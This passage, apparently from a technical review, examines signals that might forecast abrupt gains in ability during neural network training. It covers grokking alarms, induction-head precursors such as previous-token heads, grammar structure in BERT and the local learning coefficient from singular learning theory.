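ILDR rises as inputs with the same answer move closer together and the classes move apart. Like the critical dimension of Chou and colleagues, it measures how well the network has sorted its inputs, but it comes with a threshold. The alarm goes off when ILDR on held-out examples reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose that threshold on one preliminary run and kept it fixed.

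In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm always came before grokking, by 500 to 1,300 steps. The networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, so the average lead of 950 steps was about a fifth of the steps to grokking. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, the alarm came at step 5,400 and grokking at step 20,200, a lead of 14,800 steps. There was only one run on this task, and an alarm based on the overall size of the weights also gave 12,600 steps of warning. On multiplication, the weight-size alarm came late every time.

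The fixed baseline is a weakness. When Golwala trained on 40% of all pairs instead of 30%, the network grokked at step 3,000 and the alarm came 500 steps later. With 50%, grokking and the alarm both came at step 3,100. Golwala's explanation is that with plenty of data the representations reorganise at the same time as the network generalises. That may be true, but the alarm takes its baseline at step 3,000, so it could not have given a useful warning in either run.

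ILDR also gives a poor estimate of the time remaining. In a separate set of five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%. The timing also depends on what the experimenter does after the alarm. When Golwala cut the weight decay to a tenth at the alarm, grokking came 11,600 steps later on average. When Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth, two of three networks had not grokked by step 20,000. Those two are the only runs in which grokking did not follow an alarm. Golwala tested no ordinary runs that fail to grok and reports no false-alarm rate.

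Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, do report one, together with the lead time. Their method tracks how confident the network is in the right answers:

1. At each training step, record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples.
2. Summarize the 100 values by 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.
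3. Over a window of training, fit a linear rule that predicts the next set of percentiles from the recent ones.
4. Measure how badly the rule reproduces the window. This error is the residual.

The residual stays low while the network's confidence changes in a simple, regular way, and rises when that pattern changes. The chosen alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows.

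Wang and colleagues tested it on new runs of modular addition, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not. They also tried a looser and a stricter threshold:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 | 31% |
| 10 × baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 | 40% |
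| 20 × baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported | 40% |

Since 29% of the runs grokked, an alarm from the loosest rule added little information. The chosen rule did better, but most of its alarms were still false. Its median lead time before grokking has a 95% confidence interval of 142 to 2,426 steps, in networks that typically grok at around step 3,400. The rule detected no grokking in another set of runs, which began from random starting points that Wang and colleagues had already used.

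Wang and colleagues also report a more favorable result, that the residual ranks a random grokking run above a random non-grokking one about 93% of the time. This figure covers all possible thresholds, but someone running a monitor has to choose one. It also depends on how the score is built. When runs from a different pool were scored by their highest residual, the figure was 41%, which is worse than guessing, while the overall size of the weights reached 98%. Weight size separated the two kinds of run well, but it gave no timely alarm when the researchers set its threshold to match the residual's false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues present the residual as a way to find periods of training worth a closer look, and explicitly not as a universal early warning.

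### 466 runs under stricter rules

Howe tested a range of alarms for grokking before turning to language models. The tests used 466 existing runs of transformers on modular arithmetic and simpler networks on the MNIST digits. Many runs included interventions that changed the time to grokking by a factor of up to about 100. Some interventions held the overall size of the weights fixed, which broke the usual link between weight size and generalisation. Howe chose thresholds using only one set of runs, and allowed false alarms in at most 5% of negative runs.

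Forecasting worked when the test runs resembled those used for tuning. On MNIST, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before grokking, and raised no false alarms on the networks that had learned the wrong structure. On new runs, for which Howe had publicly recorded the predictions in advance, the lead was 18,000 steps. However, Chou and colleagues classed this kind of MNIST experiment as spurious grokking, so the success may not carry over to more natural cases.

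Howe then tuned the forecasters on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. The median lead of the alarm based on weight size fell to zero. The combined forecaster's performance also collapsed. It had been the best at avoiding false alarms because it used weight size to identify conditions in which ordinary networks never generalise, but the interventions made networks generalise in exactly those conditions. A simpler probe of what the network had learned, without the extra signals, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it is prone to false alarms when runs that never generalise look like runs that do. Training recipes change from one model to the next, so developers who choose the forecaster with the fewest false alarms may be choosing the one most likely to fail on a new recipe.

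On the algorithmic tasks, no forecaster that Howe tried met the 5% limit, because the negative runs included networks that had formed the right internal structure but could not turn it into correct answers. These networks showed more signs of progress than the successful networks did before grokking. The modular addition experiments of Nanda and colleagues did not examine this case.

One of Howe's failed probes used the spectrum of the network's internal activity and did not need the correct answers. It gave a lead of 34,200 steps and passed its first validation. Howe then recorded the rule publicly and tested it on new runs, where it raised false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. A run-by-run check showed that the probe had mostly been detecting the experimenter's intervention. Because that intervention had changed when grokking occurred in the original runs, the probe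 could appear to forecast grokking when it was only detecting the intervention.

Thresholds did not transfer between MNIST and modular arithmetic in either direction. On MNIST, the fix that still worked after a change of training recipe combined the simple probe with a condition on weight size. Howe took the limits for that condition from earlier studies of how weight size governs the delay, instead of fitting them to the runs. The combination gave a lead of 12,400 steps, 53% of the delay, and missed no grokking run, but it was possible only because part of the mechanism was already known from those studies.

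## Induction heads: forecasting an ability from the circuit that precedes it

In Howe's grokking runs, the alarm that still worked after the training recipe changed relied on knowing the mechanism in advance. Researchers know in detail how language models perform one ability, copying. When a sequence of words starts to repeat, the model predicts that it will continue as it did the first time. Two components produce this behaviour together, and one usually forms before the other.

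### Attention heads and the induction circuit

A transformer processes text as a sequence of words or pieces of words, called tokens. For each position it keeps a list of numbers that describes the token there, and every layer adds information to that list. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. In a model that predicts the next token, each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the list at the current position. A head "attends" to the positions with large weights.

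An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Suppose the text so far is A B C D A. Predicting B takes two steps, in different layers:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At position 2, it records that the token before B was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 5 matches any position whose recorded predecessor is A. Position 2 fits, so the head attends there and copies the value, which raises the probability of B.

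The circuit works for any tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training, so researchers can detect induction heads by giving the model a repeated random sequence. They measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. This measure, called the prefix-matching score, runs from 0 to 1. An ordinary network with a single layer cannot form the circuit, because the induction head needs the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

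### An abrupt change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form abruptly. In models with more than one layer, the heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the first 1–2% of training for a large model.

In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there, at nearly the same level in small and large models. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5.)

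Unlike most abilities, this one produced a visible bump in the loss curve, because copying helps with much ordinary text. In the training data for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), 31.7% of tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the same passage.

To test whether the heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at every position with the key just before it:

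new key(*j*) = *s* × key(*j*) + (1 − *s*) × key(*j* − 1),

where training sets *s* between 0 and 1. This builds the previous-token step into the head itself. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed heads from trained networks. In small models that consisted only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

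The evidence for large models is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models and had about 15 checkpoints for each. They acknowledge that some broader change, such as the network learning to combine its layers, might produce both the heads and the improvement.

Even if induction heads do cause the improvement, they are a poor early warning because they form as it happens. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small network on a task that required copying a label from earlier in the sequence, and the strength of its induction heads rose just as the loss dropped. The previous-token step may be a better indicator, because supplying it in advance in the architecture experiment made the ability appear earlier.

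### Predicting the date from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, set out to predict the date before training starts. They varied the batch size *B*, the number of text sequences in each update of the weights, and the context length *C*, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates before induction heads start to form is

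*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62).

The numerator is about 574,000. With *B* = 16 and *C* = 1,024, the two factors in the denominator are about 2.79 and 73.5, and their product is about 205. The heads should therefore start to form after 574,000 / 205, or about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so this is about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size would reduce the number of updates by 23% but increase the number of tokens by 55%, because each update would use twice as much text.

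Across 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed token counts correlated at .986. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it usually explained 80–90% of the variation. Repeating six settings with two more random starting points changed the timing very little.

The equation contains no term for model size, because size made no detectable difference (*p* = .966). Three-digit addition in GPT-3, by contrast, depended heavily on size. If size does not affect when copying appears, a developer could predict when it will appear in a large model, before starting the large run, by training a small model with the same batch size and context length.

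The evidence on model size is limited, though. Within the statistical uncertainty, a 140-fold increase in parameters, from 50 million to 7 billion, could still nearly halve or nearly double the amount of training before induction heads form. All the models above 350 million parameters also came from one family, Pythia, whose members share the same batch size and context length.

The effect of context length may depend on the task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a minimal copying task mathematically and found that the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. But in Aoyama and colleagues' equation, longer contexts reduce the number of updates before one forms. To explain a similar conflict with another study, they suggest that a longer passage of natural text contains more repetition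 and gives the network more tokens per update, whereas in an artificial retrieval task a longer context mainly makes the right token harder to find.

Aoyama and colleagues also predicted whether the heads would form at all. They trained 60 networks on text with controlled amounts of repetition, described by two numbers. Frequency, *F*, is the share of tokens that complete a pattern of the form A B … A. Reliability, *R*, is how often B then follows. The fitted boundary is

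*R* = 0.156 × *F*^−0.378.

If 10% of tokens complete such a pattern, B has to follow about 37% of the time for the heads to form. If only 1% do, it has to follow about 89% of the time. A developer can measure both numbers before training, but the boundary comes from two-layer networks with a context of 64 tokens.

### The previous-token head as an alarm

The equation predicts the same training step for every run with the same settings, but such runs do not all acquire the ability at the same step. Howe studied this variation in the 30 small language models, two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language that differed only in their random starting point. A network counted as having the ability once its advantage on repeated random sequences reached 2 nats, or about seven times the probability for the right token, at two evaluations in a row. The alarm went off when a previous-token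 score in the first layer reached 0.10, which means that a head gave roughly a tenth of its attention to the preceding token.

This alarm had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the arrival of the ability. Its median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point, and individual leads ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps. The loss threshold had a median lead of 50 steps. The networks' copying also improved slightly before the jump, but this improvement did not predict when the jump would come (rank correlation −0.03).

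Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how much the lead varied, then predicted that the arrival would be 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This prediction was correct in all 15 of the remaining runs. It improves on guessing, but only modestly, because all 30 arrivals fell within a 1,750-step range, which the alarm narrowed to 300 steps.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained another 15 networks that could not acquire the ability. Ten trained on a version of the language with no repetition, so copying did not help, and five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them.

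Howe then recorded the rule publicly and tested it on new runs. The first blind test used wider networks and a language with less repetition, and the forecast interval was right in all 10 runs. In the second, Howe replaced the language, and the interval was right in 9 of 10 runs. Three blocked runs in each test produced no alarms.

### A language that defeats the simple alarm

Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in the runs without repetition and cause false alarms. They did not form, because the next-token probabilities in this language depended only on the current token. A head that attended to the previous token could therefore improve predictions only if the network was also learning to copy.

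Natural languages are different, since the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone. Howe therefore built a "trap" language in which the next token depended on the previous token as well as the current one, which made previous-token heads useful in themselves. In 10 runs where Howe had blocked copying, the simple alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400.

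If one half of the circuit has another use, its presence is weak evidence that the other half is coming. The same problem could affect any alarm based on a component that serves several abilities, as components of large models often do.

Howe repaired the alarm by also requiring the network to be slightly better on repeated sequences at the same evaluation where the previous-token score was high. Slight improvement alone would not have worked, because it gave a brief false alarm in 2 of the 10 runs where copying did arrive. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In the 10 successful runs, the alarms went off in the same order as copying arrived, a median of 1,900 steps earlier.

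Across all of Howe's experiments, there were no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, counting the simpler alarm where it was sufficient and the combined alarm elsewhere. This is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. For the trap language alone, which had only 10 blocked runs, the rate could be as high as 26%. Howe also chose the added condition with a particular trap in mind, and a language in which slight copying and previous-token heads both appear for other reasons might still cause false alarms.

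### The ability arrives at 1.19 times the alarm time

The fixed lead of about 975 steps survived both blind tests, but it turned out to depend on the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Measured as a proportion, the gap was much more stable. In 80 runs whose arrival times differed by up to a factor of three, the alarm came after a median of 84.3% of the steps to the ability, with a range of 74% to 90%. The ability therefore arrives at about

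1 / 0.843 ≈ 1.19 times the alarm time.

An alarm at step 5,000 would predict an arrival at about step 5,950. Howe found this rule in existing runs, then tested it on five new runs at a learning rate the earlier ones had not used. All five arrivals came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time, within the recorded interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times.

| Test | Change from the original runs | Arrivals inside the interval | False alarms |
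|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | None | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | New language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test (proportional rule) | New learning rate | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The third test was easier to pass than the others because its interval is wide enough to cover everything Howe had seen in the earlier 80 runs. For an alarm at step 5,000, the interval runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, which is about four times as wide as the fixed one. Howe's alarm still gives a usable date, unlike Xu's much earlier alarm for grokking.

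Nobody knows why the fraction is close to 84%. Howe hypothesizes that the circuit competes with other things the network could be learning. The learning-rate result also shows that the equation of Aoyama and colleagues is incomplete, because it has no term for the learning rate. They used the same rate for every model they trained themselves.

### Public checkpoints

Howe looked for the same sequence in models that other organisations had trained. Pythia is a family of language models with many public checkpoints from each training run. In five Pythia runs, with 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token score was already about 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, while the induction score was 0.019 and copying had barely begun. By the next checkpoint, about 2.1 billion tokens into training, the induction score was 0.93 and the advantage on repeated text was 9.7 nats. The alarm came before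 the best loss threshold in four of the five runs.

All five models gained the ability at the same checkpoint, as Aoyama and colleagues would predict for models with the same batch size and context length. These runs therefore cannot test whether the alarm distinguishes models that gain the ability early from those that gain it late.

The previous-token head also formed before the copying ability in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first generation, the head had formed by 8 billion tokens and copying passed the 2-nat threshold by 12 billion. In the second, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens, and copying ability had appeared by the next checkpoint Howe used, at 21 billion. Because those two checkpoints are so far apart, the real lead in the second generation could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 billion tokens.

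OLMo is also a hard case for the equation. Its updates cover about 4 million tokens each, so the equation predicts a transition at a little over 1 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of the fit because they thought the transition was probably over by the first saved checkpoint, at 4 billion. Yet Howe measured a copying advantage of only 0.71 nats at 8 billion. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since the equation predicts when a head's attention score first rises, while Howe measures when performance reaches a fixed level. Even so, the prediction may be several times too early for OLMo.

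One Pythia model later lost much of the circuit. Its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, so an ability that appears during training may not remain in the finished model.

Howe states the study's limits. It covers only one ability, in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages and in public models of at most about a billion parameters. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository, but no third party held them. Most importantly, researchers already knew that previous-token heads come before induction heads, but they know of no such precursor for most abilities that worry developers.

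### Grammar in BERT

Grammar offers a second case in which an internal structure comes before an ability. BERT is an earlier type of language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models from three random starting points and tracked two measurements:

- Syntactic attention structure is the tendency of some heads to attend to grammatically related words, such as from "nests" to "ugly" in "ugly nests". The researchers scored it by how often a head's strongest attention matched the links in a standard grammatical analysis.
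- Grammatical ability is accuracy on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. The model succeeds if it gives that one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps in every run. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of the drop, and grammatical ability jumped during its later part. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

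Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised the structure. When they penalised it throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared, which is good evidence that the structure contributes to the ability. But the penalised models still scored 67% on the sentence pairs after 100,000 steps, against 74% for ordinary models. Models rewarded for the structure also scored 74%, so strengthening it did not improve grammar, and their loss was much worse.

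As a warning, the structure has several weaknesses. Both jumps fall within the same 10,000-step drop in the loss, so the lead is short. The amount of structure did not correlate with ability across runs from different starting points, whereas Howe's alarm ranked such runs almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues also date each jump by the point where a curve bends most sharply over the whole run:

the step *t* that maximises [*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

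where *f* is the measurement and Δ is a fixed number of steps. A monitor could not compute this in time. With Δ = 5,000, it would have to wait 5,000 steps to see the bend, which is half the length of the drop, and a sharper bend might still follow. A fixed threshold would avoid the problem, but the study did not test one.

The number of dimensions needed to describe the model's internal representations provided an earlier signal, and measuring it did not require grammatical analysis. This number fell steeply just before the attention structure appeared, then rose until grammatical ability arrived. Nobody has yet tested the fall as a warning sign on runs in which the model never develops grammatical ability.

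### Circuits in larger models

In-context learning usually means picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which is more impressive than copying. A warning sign for induction heads would be much more valuable if it also predicted that ability.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found some support for this in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The heads that mattered most for learning from examples were function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In Pythia, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out behaving like induction heads. The 15,000-step gap gave no advance warning of a jump in accuracy on the tasks, because accuracy had already begun to improve at around step 1,000 and then rose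 gradually.

Şahin and colleagues tested the connection directly. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which removed most of the training signal for copying. At step 5,000, the model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

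The model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, it scored 19.5% at the end of training, close to the normal model's 20.6%. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it scored 22.1% to the normal model's 15.1%, and both models acquired the ability at similar times. The usual abrupt change in the loss did not occur, so an observer waiting for that change, or for strong induction heads, would have missed the broader ability. The main comparison rests on one run of each model, although a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

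The circuit for learning from examples may also be harder to monitor. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters sort sentences into two classes with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". About 20 heads record the class of each example at its label, and about 90 others find the labels whose class matches the new sentence. The second group works like induction heads but matches meaning instead of exact tokens. No head contributes more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, and disabling six of the recording heads did no more damage than disabling six random ones. An alarm for this circuit would need to detect weak changes across many heads, whereas Howe's could track a single strong one.

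In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tried a more general signal, the participation ratio, on three models with about a billion active parameters. The ratio measures how many different directions a head's output uses across a set of test sequences. It rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens in the strongest induction head of Pythia's billion-parameter model. That head first passed Xu's threshold for induction at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint, nearly 12 times as far into training.

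That lead is probably overestimated, because the previous checkpoint in the series was at 1.07 billion tokens. Xu also reports that at least one head in the same model was already well past the threshold at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The comparison covers only heads that Xu already knew would become induction heads. The ratio is also high in heads that specialise in other things, so it cannot show on its own which ability is coming.

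Xu also found that the heads that first formed the induction circuit overlapped by only about a third with those in the finished model's circuit. Researchers who identify the important heads in a finished model and trace them back through training could therefore miss the ones that first produced the ability. Howe's monitor avoids this by taking the highest score among all the heads it checks.

Some jumps depend more on the training schedule than on the gradual assembly of a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed a billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through about 4 trillion tokens of training and a short final stage on curated data. In that final stage, accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on easy science questions, and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice task about colours, probably because the new data resembled the tests. A rule such as Howe's relies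 on training conditions staying the same for the rest of the run, so it could not have predicted the timing of these jumps from earlier checkpoints, although the developers knew in advance when they would switch the data.

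## The local learning coefficient: stages in the training of small transformers

Howe's alarm for copying requires a known precursor, but the local learning coefficient (LLC) might not. The LLC measures how much freedom there is to make small changes to a network's weights without raising the loss. Researchers can estimate it at any checkpoint without a theory of what the network is learning.

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models. For example, if a neuron passes on positive inputs and otherwise outputs zero, doubling every weight into it and halving every weight out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. More of this freedom makes the loss landscape more degenerate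 and the LLC lower.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Start at a local minimum of the loss and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε approaches zero, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ,

where *c* is a constant and λ is the LLC. (Some landscapes add a factor that depends on the logarithm of ε and changes much more slowly.) Each halving of ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

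Three small cases show how the exponent works, with the formula in each giving the loss above its minimum:

- *x*² + *y*². The points within the threshold form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so the LLC is 1.
- *x*² in two dimensions, where *y* has no effect. The points form a strip of width 2√ε. Its area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.
- *x*⁴ in one dimension. The points form an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

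If ε falls 10,000-fold, the disc shrinks 10,000-fold, the strip 100-fold and the interval only 10-fold.

Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the LLC, and a direction in which the loss stays flat adds nothing. If the loss rose quadratically in every direction for a network with 3 million weights, its LLC would be 1.5 million. Weights can also compensate for each other. With a loss of (*x* + *y*)², raising *x* and lowering *y* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the two weights together have an LLC of 1/2 rather than 1.

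The LLC does not measure steepness. With a loss of 100*x*² + *y*², the disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but its area is still proportional to ε, so the LLC is still 1.

### Estimating the LLC with noisy samples

Nobody can measure a volume directly in millions of dimensions. The usual estimator, which Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced, adds noise to the weights and measures how much the loss rises:

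1. Start from the weights saved at a checkpoint.
2. Take a small step that combines the downhill direction of the loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise.
3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, in several independent chains, and record the loss.
4. Calculate

LLC estimate = *n*β × (average loss along the chains − loss at the checkpoint).

Here *n* is the number of examples and β is the inverse temperature. Their product controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. In a degenerate landscape, the noise can move the weights far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. If the loss along one direction is *x*^*k* with *k* even, and the pull is weak, the average rise in loss is 1/(*k* × *n*β). Multiplying by *n*β gives 1/*k*, which is 1/2 for *x*² and 1/4 for *x*⁴, as in the examples above.

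Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of a language model with 3 million parameters. This took about 200 hours for one training run on a data-centre GPU. They used fewer chains for later runs, which cut the time to about two hours per run on one of Google's AI chips.

The sampler also needs tuning. If its steps are too large, the estimate diverges, and if they are too small, it never settles. If the pull is too weak, the chains drift to a better solution elsewhere. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints. Someone monitoring a live run would have to choose settings before the later checkpoints existed, and those settings might fail later.

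Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, changed only the sampler's pull and step size on identically trained networks, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude, so estimates are comparable only when these settings are the same. Even then, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trust the ranking of the estimates but not their values.

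Theory gives the true LLC for a few simple models. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested the estimator on linear networks that pass 100 inputs through a bottleneck of width *r*, where the LLC should be 100*r* − 0.5*r*². The curve fitted to the estimates had this form, but its coefficients were about 13–14% too small.

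The estimates for polynomials were also too low. A likely reason is that high powers of small numbers are almost zero (0.5 to the hundredth power is about 10^−30), so the sampler cannot distinguish a weight that barely affects the output from one that has no effect. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials can coincide when the inputs are limited to a short interval, but this is less likely because two different polynomials can agree at only finitely many points.

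### Free energy and sudden switches

Singular learning theory also explains why learning might be abrupt. Bayesian inference does not settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them, giving more to those that fit the data better. The probability of a region of similar solutions is proportional to *e*^−*F*, where *F* is its free energy:

*F* ≈ *n* × loss + LLC × log *n*.

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. With few examples, a simple and slightly inaccurate solution can have the lower free energy. As *n* grows, the first term grows faster than the second, so the more accurate solution eventually has the lower free energy.

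Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A and an LLC 5 higher. B wins once 0.01*n* is greater than 5 log *n*, which happens at about *n* = 4,170:

| Examples (*n*) | B's gain in accuracy, 0.01*n* | B's cost in complexity, 5 log *n* | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 23,000 to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for A |
| 4,400 | 44.0 | 41.9 | 8 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for B |

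The preference switches almost completely between 3,000 and 5,000 examples, even though neither solution changes and the amount of data grows steadily. The formula leaves out smaller terms that could move the crossing point. Anyone who knew the loss and LLC of both solutions could calculate the switch in advance, but for a new ability nobody has the second solution yet, so its loss and LLC can't be measured.

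The theorem concerns Bayesian inference as the amount of data grows, whereas a training run uses gradient descent over a growing number of steps. Cullen and colleagues warn against equating the two. In grokking, the training set is fixed, so *n* does not change as the network goes from memorising to generalising. Hoogland and colleagues likewise treat the theorem as an analogy that motivates their method.

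*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the tradeoff to explain why a network can gain a general ability and then lose it. The team trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters to predict the next output of a hidden linear rule, drawn from a fixed set, after seeing example pairs of inputs and outputs. When the set was of intermediate size, the networks first approached a method that works for any linear rule, then specialised in the rules they had seen. The general method is simpler but slightly less accurate on the training rules, so the tradeoff should favour it early and the specialised one later. LLC estimates supported this account, but Carroll and colleagues compared two solutions they already knew and did not forecast when the switch would happen.

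### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues asked whether the LLC could reveal stages of learning that nobody had specified in advance. They trained a two-layer transformer with attention heads only on ordinary text, estimated the LLC throughout training, and divided the run wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the network during each stage:

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
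|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The network learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The match is good evidence that the LLC reflects real developments, because none of the measurements in the last column were used to divide training into stages. The first four stages also appeared in all five runs with different random starting points.

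The LLC fell during the third stage, which is surprising because the network was acquiring new structure. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, but they do not have a full explanation. The switches in their theory all raise the LLC, as in the example with solutions A and B. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but they say that explaining such stages theoretically is an open problem.

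A second network, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to predict from linear rules like those that Carroll and colleagues used. Its LLC fell markedly between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over the same period, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The ordinary loss alone would not have revealed this deterioration. The fall in the LLC coincided with the deterioration rather than preceding it.

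### Reading the stages during a run

The language model's LLC began to fall at about step 6,500, some 2,000 steps before the fourth stage, in which induction heads formed. This lead may not be usable during training, because Hoogland and colleagues identified the start of the fall using data from the whole run. They fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and looked for points where its slope against the logarithm of time was zero or close to it. Where this method places the start of the fall depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time, and how close to zero the slope must be to count as a plateau.

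Anyone monitoring a run would have to wait until the LLC had fallen far enough to rule out noise, and the study does not show how many of the 2,000 steps would then be left. They would also have to decide which plateaus matter. In three of the five runs, the method split the last stage in two, although the researchers know of no new ability that appeared there. The researchers attribute no meaning to these extra boundaries because the estimates are noisy late in training, but the boundaries might well have set off a live alarm.

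A more promising early sign in the same study does not involve the LLC. The composition score measures how strongly a later head reads from the directions that an earlier head writes to:

composition = ‖*M* × *W*‖ / (‖*M*‖ × ‖*W*‖),

where *W* is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes and *M* is the matrix with which the later head matches positions. The heads that eventually made up the induction circuit began to compose during the second stage, before the circuit had any measurable effect on attention patterns or outputs. The score requires only the weights, so it is easy to compute at a checkpoint. But the network has 64 pairs of first-layer and second-layer heads, and Hoogland and colleagues knew which pairs to highlight because they had seen the finished circuit. They did not test whether a rise in composition among all pairs would have singled out the right ones.

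### The LLC before grokking

Grokking provides a clearer test because it has a visible transition. Cullen and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starting points. On average, the LLC rose to a peak before the network generalised, then declined as test accuracy climbed. They estimated the LLC from training data alone, so a monitor would not need a test set.

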